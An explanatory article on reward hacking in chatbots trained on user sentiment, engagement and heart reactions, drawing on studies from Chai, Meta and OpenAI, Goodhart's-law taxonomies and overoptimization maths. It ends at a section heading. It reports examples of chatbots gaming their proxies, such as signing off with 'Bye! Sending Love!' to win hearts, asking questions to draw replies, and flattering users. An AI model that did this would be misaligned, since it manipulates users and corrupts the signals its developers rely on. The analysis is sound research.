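# Reward hacking in chatbots trained on user sentiment and engagement

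## How chatbots are trained on what users do and feel

A chatbot that learns from its users is reward hacking when it raises a measured score without improving the conversations the score is meant to reflect. Companies that run chatbots record whether users write back, how positive their next messages sound, whether they tap a heart under a reply, and whether they open the app again the next day. Developers can train a chatbot to increase these measures, and it can become very good at this without having better conversations, because no log directly records the quality of a conversation.

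*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of training a chatbot, using the example of a user who writes that she froze when her turn came to board a roller coaster at Disney World. One model's replies scored higher the more positive the user's next message was predicted to be. It answered that she must have been scared. Another model was scored on how cheerful its own reply was, and it answered that it sounded like a lot of fun. Both scores measure positive feeling, but only the first model responded to what the user had written. A chatbot could still exploit the prediction-based score by quickly changing the subject, since that may also lead to a cheerful message.

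### The training loop

For training purposes, a chatbot is a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far. Training on user reactions makes some replies more probable and others less. This training loop looks much the same in small academic experiments and in Meta's apps.

Developers start with logs of users' conversations with chatbots. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and bot reply over several months. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a bot reply, from Chai Research, whose app offers bots that play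 friends, mentors or fictional characters. Big operators have to filter and sample their logs before training on them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta drops conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, prunes near-duplicates, limits each character to 3 per cent of the sample, and reserves at least 10 per cent for opening turns.

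Each logged reply then needs a label, which comes from what the user did next. The simplest rule at Chai asks only whether the conversation went on. In a conversation of $N$ exchanges, $N-i$ user messages follow the bot's $i$-th reply, and that reply gets the label

$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N-i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $K=1$, any reply that the user answered counts as engaging. Nobody has to read the conversation to apply this rule, but it is crude because the last reply of every conversation gets a zero, even if it settled the user's question or wished her good night. Nie and colleagues also require the user to write again within ten minutes.

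Hearts need different treatment because they are so rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) label a reply from Meta's general assistant 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not. About 0.1 per cent of replies receive a heart, so nearly all the zeros are replies that the user did not rate at all. They raise the share of hearts in the training data to 10 per cent so that the model has enough examples to learn from.

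When the label is a feeling, another model has to infer it from the text, and that model's mistakes end up in the labels. Shin and colleagues first built a classifier of positive and negative text that was right about 91 per cent of the time. They used it to label users' turns in recorded dialogues, then trained a second model to predict each label before the user had written the turn, which it did with about 71 per cent accuracy.

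Users' own judgements can also mislead. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages by the satisfaction they expressed, and found that some users complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request. They corrected the labels on about 572 of these complaints, in a collection of about 186,000 labels. Without these corrections, the smaller of their two scoring models preferred the refusal in only 28.5 per cent of the test cases where refusing was right, compared with 90.4 per cent with them.

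The labels serve to train a reward model, which predicts the user's reaction so that developers can score new replies without a user present. It takes in the conversation and a candidate reply and gives out a probability $R(x,y)$ that the recorded reaction will follow. Training minimises

$$-\big[\ell \log R(x,y) + (1-\ell)\log(1-R(x,y))\big],$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to hearts that came and a low one to hearts that did not. Many companies also pay annotators to compare pairs of replies. The usual loss for such comparisons is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It pushes the score $r$ of the chosen reply $y_c$ above that of the rejected reply $y_r$. Nie and colleagues train models of both kinds.

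The easiest way to use a reward model is without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-n sampling, also called sample-and-rerank, the chatbot drafts $n$ replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues began with four drafts. Rejection sampling applies the same selection to training data. Nie and colleagues generate several replies to a logged message, keep the best one if its score clears a threshold, and fine-tune the chatbot on the replies they kept.

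Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The chatbot generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

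The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to answer the roller-coaster message with sympathy or with cheer. A policy that answers with cheer 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.37 (in natural logarithms), and one that does so 99% of the time has 0.64. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

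Jaques and colleagues justified the penalty by arguing that nobody knows the true reward in conversation, and that a chatbot trained without the penalty can drift into nonsense that scores well. Shin and colleagues got a similar effect by continuing to train on human replies alongside the reward. At Meta, Nie and colleagues measured divergence from a running average of the initial model and later checkpoints. Their penalty therefore limits how fast the chatbot changes more than how far it ends up from the initial model.

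No user takes part in this stage. Nie and colleagues keep a logged conversation fixed and optimise only the next reply, so the reward reflects one predicted reaction and nothing that happens later. Users are involved again when the company runs an A/B test of the new version, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a system. Their reactions go into the next log. Meta's team built 15 versions this way, the first seven before the public launch in July 2024.

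### When a higher score is reward hacking

The proxy is the measured score that training raises. True quality is what the proxy stands for, such as a conversation the user would endorse on reflection, and every study has to use some stand-in for it, often ratings by paid judges. Han and colleagues do not claim to optimise users' actual satisfaction and describe hearts as a practical substitute. The reward model only predicts the proxy, so a policy can exploit its errors by producing replies that it wrongly predicts users will love. A policy can also earn real hearts with replies that do the user no good.

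Reward hacking means raising a proxy for quality through behaviour that leaves true quality unchanged or lowers it. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot too strongly to earn heart reactions, it began using closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often tap a heart at the end of a warm exchange. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

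A bad reply is not enough to show reward hacking. Shin and colleagues also tested a model that had only imitated recorded conversations and had never received a sentiment score. It too told the frightened rider that this sounded fun, an ordinary error caused by misreading the message. The model rewarded for its own cheerfulness gave almost the same answer, and nobody can tell from that one reply whether the reward produced it or the model carried it over from the imitation stage. Evidence of reward hacking would have to include such replies becoming more common as the score rises, while quality stalls or falls.

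Sycophancy is a narrower term for agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Reward hacking can produce it wherever users react well to praise. But a chatbot that ends every message with a question to draw another reply is hacking an engagement score without flattering anyone. A chatbot could also learn flattery from the text it imitated, without being trained on any user score.

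Tampering with the reward channel would mean interfering with the record, for instance by writing hearts into the log or altering the reward model's parameters. The chatbots in these studies influence the score through their replies, which for Meta's AI characters can include generated images as well as text. When one of them collects more hearts in a live test, those hearts come from users pressing the button.

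### Sentiment, engagement and approval

User reactions differ a good deal in how often they occur and how much they reveal.

| Signal | What developers record | How often it is available | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive the user's next message sounds, or the bot's own reply | A classifier can score any message, but only about 18% of follow-ups gave explicit feedback on the reply in a sample by Peng and colleagues | The user feels understood or enjoys the conversation |
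| Engagement | Whether the user writes again; messages per session; words typed; return on a later day | After nearly every reply; return visits only after days or weeks | The user finds the conversation interesting |
| Approval reactions | Hearts, thumbs up or down, star ratings, votes | Hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI replies, as Han and colleagues report; Chai asks for stars on 5% of replies | The user liked this particular reply |

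Some user actions are hard to classify. Many chatbots, for example, have a button that requests a different reply. Users can reject a reply with one tap of this button, but they may only be curious about what else the bot would produce. Irvine and colleagues count every reply replaced this way as unengaging.

Developers have chosen among these signals largely according to how easy they are to collect. Jaques and colleagues told their test users to vote on individual replies but still got too few votes to train on, so they favoured signals that users give off without trying. Such signals are plentiful because they are by-products of talking, but this also makes them ambiguous. A user may write back because she is enjoying herself or because the bot misunderstood her. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection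 of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of the messages refined or corrected an earlier request, so the length of those conversations largely reflects users' attempts to get a better answer. People who talk to a companion bot for company may behave quite differently, but the finding shows that extra messages are not always a sign of enjoyment.

Estimates of how much feedback users give in conversations vary between studies. Peng and colleagues, who also used WildChat, found explicit feedback in 18 per cent of follow-up messages (17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive). Jin and colleagues' figures come to about 38 per cent when the opening message of each conversation is excluded, at least partly because they also counted users who merely clarified a request. Their figure for praise was similar to Peng and colleagues', at just under 2 per cent.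 A reward based on what users write about the replies will therefore mostly reflect complaints.

According to Irvine and colleagues, companies usually want return visits most, but these are the hardest signal to train on. Measuring how many users are still active on the thirtieth day takes thirty days, and each test group has to keep the same chatbot throughout. Developers therefore train on a faster signal that tends to correlate with return visits. The chatbot's score is then a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for whether the chatbot serves the user well.

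### From hand-written rewards to production feedback

Early rewards for open-ended conversation involved no users at all. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wanted to cure a common failing of chatbots that had learned to predict the next line of film subtitles: they answered almost anything with "I don't know" or fell into loops. The remedy was a set of formulas for a good turn, which two simulated speakers then tried to maximise in conversations of up to five turns. One formula rewarded a turn $a$ for being easy to answer:

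$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a).$$

Here $S$ is a hand-picked list of $N_S = 8$ dull replies, $N_s$ is the length of reply $s$, and $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability that an ordinary chatbot would give that reply next. The reward is higher when the dull replies are less likely. A second term, $r_2$, penalised a speaker for repeating its previous turn, and $r_3$ measured how well the new turn and the preceding ones predicted each other. The total reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

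Li and colleagues gave coherence half the weight because they foresaw replies that would score highly but make no sense. The list of eight dull replies has a similar weakness, since a turn can make those eight unlikely and still invite a dull reply that isn't on the list. Li and colleagues argued that dull replies lie close together in the model's internal representation, so suppressing some should suppress others.

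In 2019, researchers began to base rewards on the user's reactions instead of the chatbot's text. Shin and colleagues used the user's predicted sentiment. Jaques and colleagues combined the user's expressed sentiment with the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, and laughter, which they measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the bot for asking questions, and noted that it could easily exploit this reward because no user had to respond. The same is true of any score computed on the bot's own words. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) used DeepMoji, a sentiment detector based on emojis, to score the bot's own lines while it talked to a fixed copy of itself, and also penalized repetition and toxicity. In *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes* (2021), Su, Jhan and colleagues again scored the other party, but used a second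 chatbot in that role during training. The reward rose when this partner sounded joyful or wrote longer sentences. A simulated partner is cheap and can keep talking indefinitely, but the bot learns how to influence that partner, and people may respond to other things.

By 2023 Chai was training chatbots on user behaviour in an app with millions of daily users. Meta later published several accounts of similar training. Han and colleagues predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, and gave that prediction a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. One method from Jin and colleagues instead uses the content of a user's complaint. The model rewrites the disappointing reply based on the complaint, and training then favours the rewrite over the original.

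Developers have become more cautious about training chatbots directly on user signals. Nie and colleagues tried reward models for continued conversation, hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback, but kept only those for continued conversation and thumbs up. They used these two to select training examples, and called the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their main reward comes from trained annotators, whose judgements they could control more closely than noisy user traffic. However, the annotators rank replies by how engaging they are, and user behaviour still guides the chatbot's development through A/B tests of each new version, where the primary measures of success are how many users engage and how much.

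## Why a score and the quality it stands for come apart

A company can reduce a reward model's mistakes by collecting more labels or building a larger model, but neither makes users' reactions a better guide to the quality of a conversation.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing for a measure can break its link with a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure was seen to track the goal. In causal Goodhart, an action raises the measure without advancing the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. Several of these can affect the same chatbot at once.

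### Selecting for lucky errors

Suppose a chatbot drafts 16 replies to the frightened roller-coaster rider and shows her the one that the reward model scores highest. Each draft's score is $P = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its quality and $E$ is an error unrelated to quality. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The winning draft is probably better than average, but its score probably overstates its quality.

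The variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at about 2.5. To find out how much of that is quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that reduces to the following when both means are zero:

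$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's quality averages about 1.25 and the rest of its score is luck. With a noisier reward model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winning score would rise to 3.9, but the gain in quality would shrink to 0.8.

| Drafts ($n$) | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality | KL divergence, $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ |
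|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

Quality lags behind the score in every row of the table, but it never falls. If quality declines as the score rises in an experiment, independent normal errors cannot fully explain the decline.

Selecting the highest-scoring draft also weakens the correlation between score and quality. The correlation is 0.71 across all drafts but only about 0.48 across the top drafts from many sets of 16, because the top drafts' scores lie close together and luck accounts for more of the differences among them. A developer who checks a reward model on ordinary drafts will therefore overestimate how well it separates good from bad among the replies that users see.

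*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score. In the example, a developer would halve every score. That makes the forecast accurate, but the same draft still has the highest score. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect at all, and the arithmetic gives the objection some support. Expected quality is half the score both before and after selection, so the statistical relationship has not collapsed.

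### Heavy tails and uneven errors

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless because very large ones almost never occur. An error $E$ has a heavy tail if $\Pr(E > x)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ increases, meaning that $e^{tx}\Pr(E > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with no gain in quality, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

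The proof constructs such a policy by leaving nearly all behaviour unchanged and making a few very overrated replies more common. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion replies. A policy that produces these replies 1 per cent of the time raises the average score by about 15. Its KL divergence is about 0.15, much less than picking the best of four drafts would produce. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 15 would require a divergence of more than 100. A KL penalty therefore gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

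The result does not depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that accepts only replies scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted replies back to that of unselected ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, quality falls as the score rises among the top scores.

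The evidence so far on whether real reward models make such errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy produced the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1 per cent of the time, it would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out rarer and larger errors.

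A model that predicts the probability that a user will react with a heart cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because its output never exceeds 1. A raw count of messages per session has no upper limit, so its errors can be heavy-tailed. Developers could cap the count, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap distorts the reward when the extreme values are real.

Errors without heavy tails can also do damage if their size depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Replies within one standard deviation of the average get scores with a random error of standard deviation 2, and all other replies get scores equal to their quality. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality. Yet replies that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only about 0.32. A score above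 4 can come from an extraordinary reply or a mediocre one with a large positive error, and the mediocre ones are hundreds of times more common. A chatbot could have this problem if the hearts users gave to pleasant small talk varied a lot with their mood, while their reactions to excellent or awful advice were consistent.

### Beyond the range of the data

In extremal Goodhart, a reward model that is accurate for every kind of reply in the logs may still fail after training, because the chatbot starts to write kinds of replies that the logs do not contain. Suppose that $c$ compliments in a reply add $10c - c^2$ points to its quality, and that logged replies contain at most two. Zero, one and two compliments then add 0, 9 and 16 points. A reward model that adds 8 points per compliment is never off by more than one point on this data. At ten compliments, it predicts 80 points, but the true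 value is 0.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The rule was always a simplification, and selection moved into the region where the simplification matters. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes at the extremes. For example, users might enjoy compliments until they decide the bot is mocking them. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases, and tests at moderate levels of optimisation give no sign of it.

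A proxy can also fail by leaving something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that allocates limited resources among several things people value, when its objective mentions only some of them. Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure, so the designers optimise only those two. With illustrative starting values, and a floor of zero for each attribute, the system might move through these stages:

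| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late in training | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system improves at first because revenue and engagement quality were too low. Beyond the even split, further gains in the proxy lower utility, and the last 1 per cent of the proxy lowers it by nearly two points.

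Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising a fixed proxy that omits some of what people value eventually leaves them worse off, whatever the starting state or optimisation method. First, going far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and uses more resources. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

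Chatbots meet these conditions only in part. A short reply that uses three sentences for reassurance has less room to correct a mistake, so warmth and accuracy compete. But a mediocre chatbot is far from the limit of what a reply can contain, and training may well make it both warmer and more accurate. The theorem applies once the easy improvements have been made. In the same model, the decline also disappears if the system holds the omitted attributes constant.

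A proxy reward that includes the real goal can still fail if it also gives a small reward for a step on the way there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models an agent that receives a large reward $M$ for reaching the final goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it has another chance. The proxy is correct except that it also gives $M/20$ for every moment the agent spends at an intermediate step. The best policy under this proxy is to stay at the intermediate step and never reach the goal. A chatbot is in a similar position when it helps a user with a practical problem. Once the problem is solved, she may not come back for weeks, so a small reward for each further message can outweigh a large one for solving it.

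### Producing the signal without the cause

Suppose users often write "thank you" after a helpful answer. A company that searches its logs for thanks will find mostly helpful conversations. A chatbot that learns to end every reply with "Did that help?" will also get thanks, because many people are polite, but its answers will be no better than before. This is causal Goodhart, and it can happen even if the reward model correctly predicts that the question leads to thanks.

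The chatbot now acts on a pattern that the company had previously only observed. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several forms of this problem, according to where in the chain of causes someone intervenes. The thanks example is closest to what they call metric manipulation. A feature of an answer can also mislead when it shares a cause with quality. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informativeness can make an answer both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to favour length, and the chatbot may write longer answers that contain no more information. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

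The adversarial variant involves other agents. Suppose an app pays people to write chatbot characters according to how many messages each character receives. Some writers will end every scene on a cliffhanger to draw more messages. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes for the money. Users who know that hearts shape the next version of the chatbot could also cause trouble by giving hearts to offensive replies.

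*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category. The objection has some force here, because the word could be stretched to cover any chatbot that earns undeserved hearts, even though reward hacking requires no intention on the chatbot's part. An ordinary training algorithm can produce it just by making high-scoring replies more probable. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

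### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure when a rising score stops meaning better replies. Doing this with people would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as true quality. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the results. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

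The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves and are unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

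Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, where the gold score is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/4\beta_{\text{bon}}$. The gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero when $\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ times that distance. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

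Best-of-n can't reach a high KL divergence in practice, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of drafts. Raising it from 2.5 to 10 takes about 60,000 drafts instead of 32, which no company would generate for every reply. Irvine and colleagues began with four drafts at Chai, which gives a divergence of 0.64. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, and when Gao and colleagues used it without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

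Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it started higher, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall that appears from the start mainly to regressional Goodhart and the eventual decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They based this interpretation on the curves and did not test it separately. Kwa and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that the errors probably depend on quality. They reason that light-tailed errors independent of quality would not make quality fall, and the reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open models.

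One test question was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The draft with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

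Most people would prefer the sponge, which points to the main limit of the design. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues state that their experiment does not capture any mismatch between its labels and what people want. The model also has no moods and does not change after a month of daily conversation, and it scored single replies to instructions, not companionship or role play. The experiment therefore does not show at what divergence a companion bot's quality would peak. If real hearts replaced the gold score, the same design would find the point at which further training earns fewer real hearts, but the users' interests might have begun to suffer well before that.

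### What a KL penalty does to the policy

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalised chatbots had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no better gold scores. The penalty stopped training from moving further along the curve, much as ending the run early would have. The researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to the training algorithm's settings.

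The policy that penalised training aims for has an exact formula. For a fixed conversation, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of reply $y$, let $R(y)$ be its reward, and let $\beta$ now be the strength of the penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$ for every reply:

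$$R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta = \lambda.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The objective is concave, so the resulting distribution maximizes it.

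The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Take again the starting policy that is equally likely to choose cheer or sympathy, and suppose the reward model gives cheer 0.6 and sympathy 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, cheer becomes $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as sympathy and has a probability of 73 per cent. With $\beta = 0.02$, the ratio is $e^5 \approx 148$, and the chatbot answers with cheer 99.3 per cent of the time. The same formula applies when the chatbot chooses between subjects. Two replies with equal rewards keep their original ratio of probabilities, and a reply that the starting policy would never give remains impossible.

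The formula does not depend on whether the reward is right, so a reply that the reward model overrates by 0.1 benefits exactly as much as one that deserves an extra 0.1. The penalty therefore limits how strongly training amplifies errors but does not filter them out. In the earlier example, where quality and error are both normally distributed, the formula raises the average score by $2/\beta$ and quality by $1/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $1/\beta^2$. Quality grows linearly with $d$ in that example, so a weaker penalty is always better. But the curves of Gao and colleagues bend downwards, so their chatbots needed a stopping point, and the penalty does not show where it is.

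### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, take up the question of the stopping point. They ask how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons, and find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

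where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows.

Both terms follow from the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. A policy whose divergence from its starting point is at most $K$ cannot raise the average reward by more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. (Picking the best of 16 drafts has $K = 1.84$, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain in score is 1.77.) The amount of data imposes a separate limit. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ replies, so even perfect use of it can only identify the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. In practice, $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$, because a smaller $K$ wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

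Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. With noiseless labels, the predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, so the curve's exact form is less certain than its slow growth. The number of comparisons, $M$, increased 500-fold, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ increased by only about 40 per cent.

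Companies with millions of labelled conversations can evidently optimise further than a small laboratory before the proxy becomes unreliable, though not in proportion to their data. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled replies with the exponential formula, but they did not test human preferences or train policies. Their result also concerns only how well a proxy recovers the judgements in its training data. If those judgements are hearts, more of them will help a chatbot collect hearts more effectively, even if hearts are a poor measure of quality.

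### When a proxy is safe to raise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take for an increase in a proxy never to reduce the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy score of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

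$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Incomplete proxies sometimes pass this test. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because failing to clean the third can never outweigh a gain in the other two. A proxy that counts only one room, the attic, is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning both other rooms.

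But chatbots choose replies with probabilities, which makes the test far harder to pass. Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies: a brush-off with quality 0, a pleasant remark with quality 1 and a real solution with quality 3. The proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. A chatbot that offers the solution 49 per cent of the time and the brush-off otherwise has an average proxy score of 0.98 and an average quality of 1.47. A chatbot that always makes the pleasant remark has a proxy score of 1 and a quality of 1. Training that moves from the first chatbot to the second raises the score but reduces quality by about a third, even though the proxy ranks all three replies correctly.

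The general result has the same cause. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for its actions, and developers can shift the weights by small amounts in any direction. Unless the two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order, or one of them is constant, some shift will raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds without exception when all probabilistic policies are available, even if only those with high proxy scores are considered. A finite set of policies, however, always has nontrivial unhackable pairs of rewards. A company that only picks one of three finished chatbots might therefore have a safe proxy that becomes unsafe once the company starts to train on it.

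A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in training. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if any change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, however unlikely training is to find that change, and they acknowledge that this is conservative. They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy.

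## Rewarding positive sentiment: avoided subjects and a narrower range

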